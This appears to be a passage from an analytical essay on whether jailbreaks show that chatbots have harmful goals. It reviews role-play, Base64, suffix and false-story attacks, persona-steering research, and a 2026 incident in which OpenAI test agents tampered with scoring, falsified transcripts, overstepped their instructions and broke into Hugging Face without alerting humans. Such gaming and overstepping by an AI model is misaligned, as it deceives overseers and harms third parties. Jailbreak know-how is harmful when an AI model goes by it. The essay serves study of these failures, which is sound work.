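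| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34 | 38 |
| Popular role-play script | 75 | 0 |
| Combination of several methods | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

The harmless opening and the reversed rules served as controls. Both attacks did much worse in their control versions, so their content mattered, not just the extra text. The set of requests was small, so 22% is only seven requests, but the strongest attacks also worked on a separate set of 317. For each model, at least one of the attacks tried on that larger set succeeded on 96% or more of the requests.

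Of the two explanations, only competing objectives seems to involve goals, and the word "objective" is misleading. It refers to the terms of the formula that developers optimize in training. Wei and colleagues point to the formula for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

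Here $r$ scores the reply $y$ to a request $x$ according to people's preferences, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, and the last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, $z$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. A refusal gains from the first term but can lose on the others, because in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic agreement. The finished model replies using only the tendencies it acquired in training, without calculating any of these terms.

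Quintin Pope, a researcher who thinks catastrophe from AI is unlikely, warns against treating such tendencies as wants in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, written when GPT-4 was new. He argues that a language model predicts text without wanting to. He compares it with water, which lowers its gravitational energy by flowing downhill but doesn't dig lakebeds deeper to lower that energy further. By the same standard, a model that continues an agreeable opening shows only a tendency to produce likely text. To establish that it has a goal, someone would have to show it arranging for such openings to occur.

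Mismatched generalization explains jailbreaks without referring to goals, and it is close to what Andréoletti means by a narrow proxy. Wei and colleagues found a clear instance of such a proxy in Claude v1.3. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role-play, and all the role-play attacks on it failed. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. This also counts somewhat against the idea that a chatbot's real goal is to satisfy the user, because a model with that goal would have no reason to refuse a harmless request.

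### Misuse, and misalignment with whom

People who think of jailbreaks as misuse would accept most of this but still object to the word "misaligned". In their view, a jailbreak is something a clever user does to a model, and the model wasn't pursuing anything unintended before the user arrived. They also think it is a lot to ask a product to refuse its user, since nobody expects that of a kitchen knife. Con artists, politicians and salespeople regularly get even humans to act against their own values, but we wouldn't conclude that a grandmother who falls for a con has bad values.

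One reply is that the developers tried to make the chatbot refuse, and it didn't. The LessWrong page *ChatGPT's Misalignment Isn't What You Think* distinguishes what is good for humanity, what OpenAI tried to do, and what OpenAI managed to do. It counts any difference between the last two as an alignment failure, whatever the user wanted. Without a standard like this, people could excuse almost any misbehavior by saying that somebody must have wanted it.

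A system can be misaligned with its maker, in the sense that it doesn't do what the maker intended, without having any goals. If a thief unlocks a stolen phone by showing its face-recognition program an altered picture, the phone does what its current user wants but not what its maker or owner intended. Nobody would infer that the phone has a goal of helping thieves. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) even treats jailbreaking as a kind of alignment that happens while the model is running. In those terms, the attacker aligns the model with his own wishes.

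Other participants think the answer depends on how hard the attacker has to work. If someone had to drug the grandmother before she became violent, we wouldn't call her a violent person, but we might if a mild insult were enough. They contrast jailbreaks with the conversations of early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing Chat aggressively tried to make its users doubt themselves. Nobody seems to have designed the inputs to cause this, and neither Microsoft nor the users wanted it. Those conversations are better evidence of the system's own tendencies than a jailbreak is, because a long enough search for a jailbreak might succeed whatever those tendencies were.

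Jailbreaking has become harder for some models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says one model took his team over seven hours to jailbreak, although they had eventually jailbroken every model they tried. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic described the jailbreak that had led to a US government response as potentially narrow.

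These reports measure the difficulty of defeating a whole product, which may include filters. Willison thinks Anthropic's work on separate classifiers is relevant to its claim. A filter can add hours to an attack without changing the model behind it, so the time taken is a poor measure of how reliably the model itself follows a rule. Davies also attributes the progress to effort and investment. People had expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, but he hadn't yet seen evidence that such understanding was the main cause of the improvement. His observation supports Andréoletti's case against alignment by default more directly than another successful jailbreak would.

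### Whether a model seeks out its own jailbreaks

Pope accepts that chatbots are vulnerable but doesn't think this shows that their values are bad. He makes this argument while discussing whether researchers should approach alignment as they would computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of attacks on a computer system soon becomes nearly worthless, because attackers adapt to it. He thinks a training method that produces good values 99% of the time would be close to a solution, because the training process doesn't search for ways to defeat it. He concedes that users do search for ways to defeat a model once it is public, but says that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself" and that the adversaries in that case are the users.

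Pope argues that perfect robustness can't be a condition for having good values, because no human would meet it. He believes that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make even the most moral person act badly. He instead judges a person or an AI system by whether it moves towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. People try to avoid torture, and a well-aligned system that knew of its weakness would likewise try to avoid attacks. Pope finds that ChatGPT doesn't turn ordinary conversations into ones that would let it violate OpenAI's policy. When he asked, ChatGPT and GPT-4 also gave answers that suggested they preferred not to be jailbroken.

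Pope's test fits the definition of a goal used here well, because it is based on what a system steers towards instead of on one bad output. But his evidence for applying it was weak. A chatbot of early 2023 had little control over its inputs, so it could hardly have looked for a jailbreak or protected itself from one. Its stated preference is weaker evidence still, because safety training would reward a model for disapproving of jailbreaks even if the disapproval affected nothing else.

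Critics of Pope raise the case of an agent that pursues a lasting goal over many steps. If its safety training ruled out an effective way of reaching that goal, the agent would have a reason to get around the training. Developers who noticed this evasion and trained against it might select for agents that hide it. This prediction is about agents that already have a strong goal of their own, so it can't show that jailbroken chatbots have one. But it means the good behavior Pope observed in ordinary chats may not carry over to systems with more to gain.

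### Whose goals a role-play reveals

A commenter on Andréoletti's post objects that goals belong to characters, not to language models. On this view, a model can write in the voice of many characters, or personas, and post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual speaker. A prompt such as DAN makes the model play a different character without changing the assistant's values. It would then make sense to ask whether a particular character is aligned, but not whether the model as a whole is.

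Andréoletti agrees that a persona is more like an agent than the whole model is, but replies that people need the whole model to be safe. Alignment by default would be true only if it were easy both to train a good persona and to make that persona dominant, even under attack. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence that making it dominant isn't easy, and weaker evidence that training it isn't easy, since some jailbreaks work without changing the persona.

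In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for personas inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using several versions of the instructions. They then averaged the activations over the replies to get a list of numbers for each role. In all three models, the largest difference between roles ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the usual assistant. They defined the "Assistant Axis", $v$, as the average for the model's normal replies minus the average over the roles, much as Arditi and colleagues had computed the refusal direction.

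They then tried 1,100 jailbreaks that told the models to play characters likely to comply with a harmful request. These succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful replies. The models usually engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

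A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when a model moves too far from the assistant. In each of several layers, it replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

This leaves $h$ unchanged if its component along the axis is at least $\tau$, and otherwise raises that component to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ at about the typical value for the ordinary assistant. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

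So these jailbreaks work partly by moving a model away from its usual persona. This explanation is probably incomplete, because about 40% of the harmful replies remained after capping. Distance from the assistant also didn't determine what the new character would do. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. The harmful traits in a role-play seem to come largely from the role the user chose.

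Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that removing the assistant character leaves a wide range of other characters, not a single one that safety training had covered up. When they pushed the models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities. Pushed to an extreme, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical. The axis along which the models were pushed was also present in models that had had no post-training, where it was associated with helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. This suggests that developers built the assistant partly out of characters the model had already learned.

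One scripted conversation also showed how quickly a harmful persona can fade. Qwen, told to play a broker of inside information, at first answered one unethical question after another. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful question, about getting a fake passport, in half of the runs. A goal uncovered by the jailbreak should have lasted longer, though this evidence comes from only one conversation.

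Some of the same study's evidence fits the misuse reading poorly. Models drifted away from the assistant persona in long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about whether AI systems are conscious, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. In one of these conversations, Qwen encouraged an increasingly isolated user to rely on it alone and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Frontier language models played most of the users, so real conversations may differ.

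The drift bears on Pope's question about steering. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. So the models mostly followed the user, with little sign that they were moving in a direction of their own. A system with the protective preferences Pope describes should also have tried to keep the assistant persona, and the models didn't keep it. But the user's messages depended partly on the model's earlier replies, so the experiment can't fully separate the two influences.

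None of the three was a frontier model, and the researchers tested them without the long reasoning that many newer models do before answering. A newer model might keep to its persona better, or might use its reasoning to stay in whatever role it had been given.

### Nonsense strings, false stories and roles

Andréoletti's list of jailbreaks contains role-play, translation, codes and gradual escalation, but no computed suffixes. His case therefore rests on attacks that are rather different from the panda's perturbation. Wei and colleagues also separate the jailbreaks they study from classic adversarial examples. A classic adversarial example usually causes a model to make an error, while a jailbreak gets it to use an ability its developers tried to restrict. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable, and one can often be reused with many requests. Computed suffixes can be reused too, but many aren't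 readable.

Among jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes are the most similar to adversarial images. A typical suffix gives the model no reason to comply and no character to play, and searches like those used to find suffixes also defeat text classifiers that have no goals. A successful suffix therefore reveals about as little about a chatbot's motives as the altered panda image does about GoogLeNet's, even though the suffix may interfere with refusal rather than recognition.

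Some jailbreaks work through the meaning of a false story. In a well-known early example, the user claims that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm and asks the chatbot to do the same. A commenter on Andréoletti's post argues that complying would be reasonable if the story were true. The user would already know the recipe by heart, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort him. On this account, the assistant has sound values but is gullible. The commenter also takes the success of such stories as evidence of those values, because an appeal to moral reasons can only work on something that responds to them.

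Another commenter replies that jailbreaks generally don't work by making the model believe something false. He compares a jailbroken model to a person who is talked into murder, without threats or rewards, while knowing that it is wrong. We would call that person unethical. The comparison is fair when an attack offers no excuse and the model weighs the request and goes ahead anyway. It doesn't fit a suffix, which doesn't talk the model into anything, or the grandmother story, if the model believes it.

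It is hard to know whether a model accepts such a story. The commenter who defends the gullible assistant also mentions that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when paraphrased. If the model were responding only to the moral reasons, a paraphrase that kept those reasons should work about as well, so some of the effect must come from the particular wording, as it does with suffixes. Researchers could test this by changing the story so that it no longer justified an answer, while keeping the wording as close as possible. If the model still complied, the story would be working more through its wording, like a suffix, than by deceiving the model.

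Role-play is the jailbreak least like an image attack. It asks the model to do something that developers often want it to do, such as write dialogue for a villain, and relies on the model to do it well. A classifier has nothing comparable, because it has no usual character to abandon. A successful role-play shows that the model will let a user's choice of character override the rule against serious harm, which is a defect in the model. Researchers would have to study the model without an assigned character to learn what it pursues by default.

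### A narrow rule and an opposed goal

One chatbot might have learned to be helpful and to refuse in response to certain cues, without ever acquiring a goal of preventing harm. Another might have a goal that conflicts with human interests, which safety training has taught it to hide. Both would refuse plainly worded harmful requests, and both might comply when the request came in Zulu or with an adversarial suffix. Andréoletti's evidence consists of replies to people who wanted something harmful, so it is a poor way to tell these chatbots apart.

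His argument makes it harder to believe in a third kind of chatbot, one that has fully adopted the rule and applies it whenever it understands a request. The Base64 results and Claude's refusal of harmless role-play both seem to result from narrower cues. Defenders of the gullible assistant can still say that a chatbot might value preventing harm and be easy to fool, but that doesn't explain attacks that only encode or translate the request, because they tell the model nothing false.

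A chatbot without a goal of preventing harm can be dangerous even if it has no hidden aims. If its behavior depends mostly on what the latest message calls for, it may help a criminal, or agree with a lonely user that he needs nobody else. The remedy depends on which problem the model has. Wider safety training or a more stable persona might fix a model that learned too narrow a safety rule, but a model hiding an opposed goal could learn to pass the wider tests too.

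The two imagined chatbots should behave differently when nobody asks for harm but a harmful act would serve a purpose of the model's own. The chatbot with the narrow rule would have no reason to do anything unusual. The other might insert a flaw into harmless work or, if it were an agent with some control over its own instructions, write itself a prompt that switched off its refusals.

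## How far a successful attack should shift beliefs about goals

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot, and a week later someone publishes a prompt that makes it give harmful instructions. A reader who thought the chatbot probably had no harmful goal now has to decide whether to change their mind, and by how much. Bayes's rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\neg G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid \neg G)}$$

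Here $G$ is the hypothesis that the chatbot has a harmful goal, and $E$ is the evidence. The rule multiplies the reader's earlier odds by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, which depends on exactly what the evidence is. "The first prompt I tried worked" is very different evidence from "one of the ten thousand prompts I tried worked", though both can lead to the same headline.

### A calculation with invented numbers

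As an illustration, suppose that each try elicits harm with probability 0.01 if the model has a harmful goal and 0.001 if it doesn't, and that the tries are independent. A tenfold difference is generous to the hidden-goal reading, because a model that hid its goal well might give in no more often than any other. The likelihood ratio for at least one success in $n$ tries is then

$$\frac{1-0.99^{\,n}}{1-0.999^{\,n}}$$

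The last column of the table shows what happens to a reader who began with a 1% belief in the harmful goal.

| Tries | Chance of a success, harmful goal | Chance of a success, no harmful goal | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 6.7 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

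An attack that succeeds on a single try is serious evidence about a machine's goals. A success found after 10,000 tries should barely change the reader's belief, because that many tries would almost certainly produce one whatever the machine's goals were.

The reader learns much more if the attacker also reports the effort. Suppose the first success came on exactly the 1,000th try. The likelihood ratio is then

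$$\frac{0.99^{999}\times 0.01}{0.999^{999}\times 0.001}\approx 0.001$$

The success itself favours the harmful goal by ten to one, but the 999 failures before it are much stronger evidence against it, so the reader's belief in the harmful goal should fall from 1% to about 1 in 84,000. With these numbers, any first success after the 255th try is evidence against the harmful goal.

An attacker provides even better evidence by continuing after the first success and counting the rest. In 1,000 tries, we would expect about ten successes if the model has the harmful goal and one if it doesn't. Three successes give a likelihood ratio of 0.12, four give 1.2, and ten give more than a million. Knowing only that the attack worked at least once in 1,000 tries is therefore very weak evidence, while knowing that it worked ten times would nearly settle the matter, at least if the two assumed probabilities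 are right.

Real searches violate the independence assumption. A gradient-guided search uses the result of each step to choose the next, so its chance of success rises as it goes on, whatever the model's goals are. The figures above therefore show only the direction of the effect, not how much a given number of search steps should shift a belief.

Even for guided searches, the likelihood ratio of a success can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of success against a model without the goal, because no probability exceeds 1. The suffix search succeeded against Vicuna-7B 99% of the time. If a search did as well against models with no harmful goal, a success could raise the odds of a harmful goal by a factor of at most about 1.01.

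### What Wolf and colleagues proved

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some harmful prompt exists for most models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, a prompt can bring out a bad behaviour however rare it was to begin with. They state in the abstract that this holds for any behaviour the model has a finite probability of showing, "within the limits of this framework". Those limits are a large part of the result, though it is easy to repeat the claim without them.

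In the framework, every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness, and a model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. Wolf and colleagues then write the model's probability distribution over text, $\mathbb{P}$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The ill-behaved part might correspond to hostile web pages in the training text, and $\alpha$ is its weight before anyone has entered a prompt. The theorem requires three things. The weight $\alpha$ must be above zero. The average score of the ill-behaved part must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever text comes first. And on text drawn from the ill-behaved part, the two parts must go on making different predictions about the next sentence, by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average.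 (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions.)

If all of this holds, then for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt after which the model's average score falls below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

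The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the ill-behaved part would produce. After a prompt $s$, the weight of that part is no longer $\alpha$ but

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}}$$

This is Bayes's rule again, applied to which kind of text the prompt comes from. Each added sentence typically multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by at least $e^{\beta}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million and $\beta$ is 10, two sentences raise that part's weight to about 83%, and a third raises it above 99.9%.

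Wolf and colleagues did not prove that every language model splits into two parts that meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely, since $\alpha$ would then be zero. It concerns only the next sentence the model produces, not a long and useful set of instructions. An attacker can't use it to find the prompt, because nobody can extract the ill-behaved part from a real model.

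For their experiments, the researchers therefore used a substitute. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave disagreeably, sampled text from the copy, and fed it to the original. After roughly three sentences the original became disagreeable too, about as fast as the theory predicts. Adding a standard prompt that asks for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The same method worked on the version of the model without safety training, but the estimated $\beta$ was only a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to elicit with a short prompt.

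The paper calls such a model "misaligned" based on the scores of its sentences. The ill-behaved part is a kind of text the model can continue, and a model could contain it without pursuing any goal. Models with and without a harmful goal would both have learned from hostile web pages, so both would have a prompt that makes them produce hostile text. The existence of such a prompt would then have a likelihood ratio close to one, and should barely shift beliefs about whether the model has a harmful goal.

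The length of the prompt isn't much more informative, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If one model is a million times less likely than another to show the behaviour unprompted, and $\beta$ is 10 for both, the bound for the safer model is only 1.4 sentences longer. Real prompts can be shorter than the bound, so it doesn't predict how long an attack has to be. But the small difference suggests that two models that behave very differently in ordinary use could look almost equally vulnerable to someone who only searches for the worst prompt.

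### Searching among prompts that people might write

One response is to keep searching for prompts but rule out strings that nobody would type. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called investigators, to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another model. The investigators produced readable prompts that got harmful answers to 100% of a subset of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. They also got a model to state falsehoods 85% of the time when that was the target.

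A readable prompt is easier to interpret than a jumbled suffix, because a reader can see whether it contains a false story, assigns a role or just makes the request, and can judge how likely a user is to write something similar. But a method that succeeds on every request would presumably succeed whether or not the model had a harmful goal, so its success rate alone is still weak evidence about goals. A clear prompt can also be one that no user would think of without an optimizer's help, so requiring readability restricts an attack less than it may seem.

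Anthropic's tool Petri relies even less on optimization. Its AI agents hold long conversations with the model under test in simulated but realistic situations, and the tool makes a first analysis of the transcripts. The original trial covered 14 frontier models and used 111 seed instructions, which tell the agents what to explore (Marks 2025, *Petri*). Because every model faces the same set of scenarios, researchers can compare how often the models misbehave, and a model that stands out from the rest is more interesting than one that fails in some scenario. The agents may still push a conversation towards misbehavior, so these rates aren't the rates in ordinary use.

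Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, and a model with a goal to hide would have the most reason to do so. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic later combined Petri with Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth. It also handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders would see its results as neutral.

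### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

A developer who wants to know how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use may test a thousand queries, but a popular chatbot answers vastly more than that every day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the small number of test queries to the much larger number in use.

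They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the share of a model's possible replies to that query that show the behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a probability of one in a million. If users send $n$ queries with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and get one reply to each, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

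This is the calculation from the illustration, except that each try has its own probability. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. For example, if each of ten million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad reply, at least one bad reply is practically certain. A single bad reply from a heavily used chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its goals, even if nobody was attacking it.

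Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It converts each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events, suggests a simple relationship for the highest scores. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

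The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose that one query in 100 reaches a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. A tenfold increase in queries has then shrunk the logarithm of the probability by a third. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the worst query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 60, though a developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would have seen almost nothing wrong.

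To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give particular harmful details. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In their detailed results, forecasts for the single worst query were that accurate 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the forecasts underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

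A second set of tests is closer to the question of goals. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the background instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, to avoid being switched off, or to move its weights or important information elsewhere. None of the system prompts came from a search for bad behaviour. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions where the probability of the bad option had stayed below 0.5 for every system prompt in the small test, the average error was 0.14. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to make the bad choice were typically off by a factor of about eleven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

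Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's answers to them might not match what it does in open-ended work. Their method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, and attackers have every reason to send queries that don't. They consider optimization as another way to find rare behaviours, but point out that it can turn up behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of prompt.

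A measured rate doesn't provide a likelihood ratio by itself. We also need to know how often a model without the goal would pick the bad option, and nobody has a control model whose goals are known for certain. If a model picks the bad option under one system prompt in 10,000, the cause might be odd wording in those prompts. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the same model chose power in many unrelated jobs, even when that took different means.

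### A break-in that nobody prompted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Misuse doesn't explain the break-in, because no attacker had searched for an input that would cause it, and neither OpenAI nor any user wanted it. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

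Each agent's security exercise was to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI didn't know that many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved this way. The exercise's designers estimate that this fault affects 30% to 40% of its programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 700 of these later took part in the attack.

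The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used AI agents to label the apparent reasons of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
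| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were labeled as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or earlier attempts. METR concludes that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

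The agents' behavior before the attack supports this. They had found a way to generate the flag without solving the task, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They were wrong, and submitting the flag would have earned them full marks. Instead they tried to swap the target program for an easier one, falsify the record of their actions, and tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. The agents kept changing their methods but worked towards the same outcome throughout, so by the definition used here, passing the exercise by any means was one of their goals. Their persistence is much stronger evidence of a goal than a single harmful reply could be.

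The records contain less evidence that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack after others found no connection to its task, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Another could have deleted or restarted machines but held back on ethical grounds, though it continued the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. These are isolated cases, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

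The agents also often wrote that they were acting outside their instructions. One acknowledged this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents' statements come closer to showing a model knowingly breaking a rule than anything in the suffix experiments, where researchers could only infer from activations that a model registered harm.

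### How much weight the incident can bear

METR has serious reservations about these findings. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and they didn't have time to check the labels in the table carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. They couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These changes were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

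Written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks because nothing guarantees that it matches what determines the model's actions. Here the reasoning and the actions mostly agree, and the actions alone would make the interest in the scorer fairly clear. But the finer distinctions in the table, such as whether an agent wanted to help others or was following an assignment, depend much more on assuming that the written reasoning is accurate.

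The 700 participants were also not independent tries. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent and didn't intend for release. They read the same messages, and hundreds joined within hours of one agent's discovery. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, but these agents were already surrounded by others that were cheating. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had found the messages, so they can't show what share of all the agents launched would have taken part.

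Other unusual conditions made an attack more likely than it would be in everyday work, though nobody designed them for that purpose. The agents' task was to break into software, the filters that normally block such work were off, and many of the agents had no permitted way to succeed. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

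A reader commenting on a post from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by one of the investigators, suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, with communication and concealment as useful steps. This fits most of the evidence. But the task required a particular method, and the agents often recognised that they were departing from it, so they were pursuing a passing score rather than the assignment. The suggestion also does not easily explain why some agents risked their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Some of them reasoned that they had little left to lose, but others described the sacrifice as altruistic.

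The incident should shift beliefs about goals a good deal more than a successful suffix should, but mainly towards the conclusion that these agents pursued a passing score without regard to the rules. The incident is much more probable if they did so than if they merely malfunctioned, whereas a desire to do harm for its own sake would make it only slightly more probable, if at all. This distinction may not reassure someone worried about the consequences, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way.

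How the agents came to behave like this is unknown. Training that rewards passing automated checks could produce agents that pursue the pass itself, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the behaviour's origin in training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants fuller inquiries to cover such questions and, according to The Decoder, accepts that one could take weeks or months. The most direct experiment would be to put the same model in new situations, some with solvable tasks and some without other agents, and see what it still worked towards. The investigators couldn't do that because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack.
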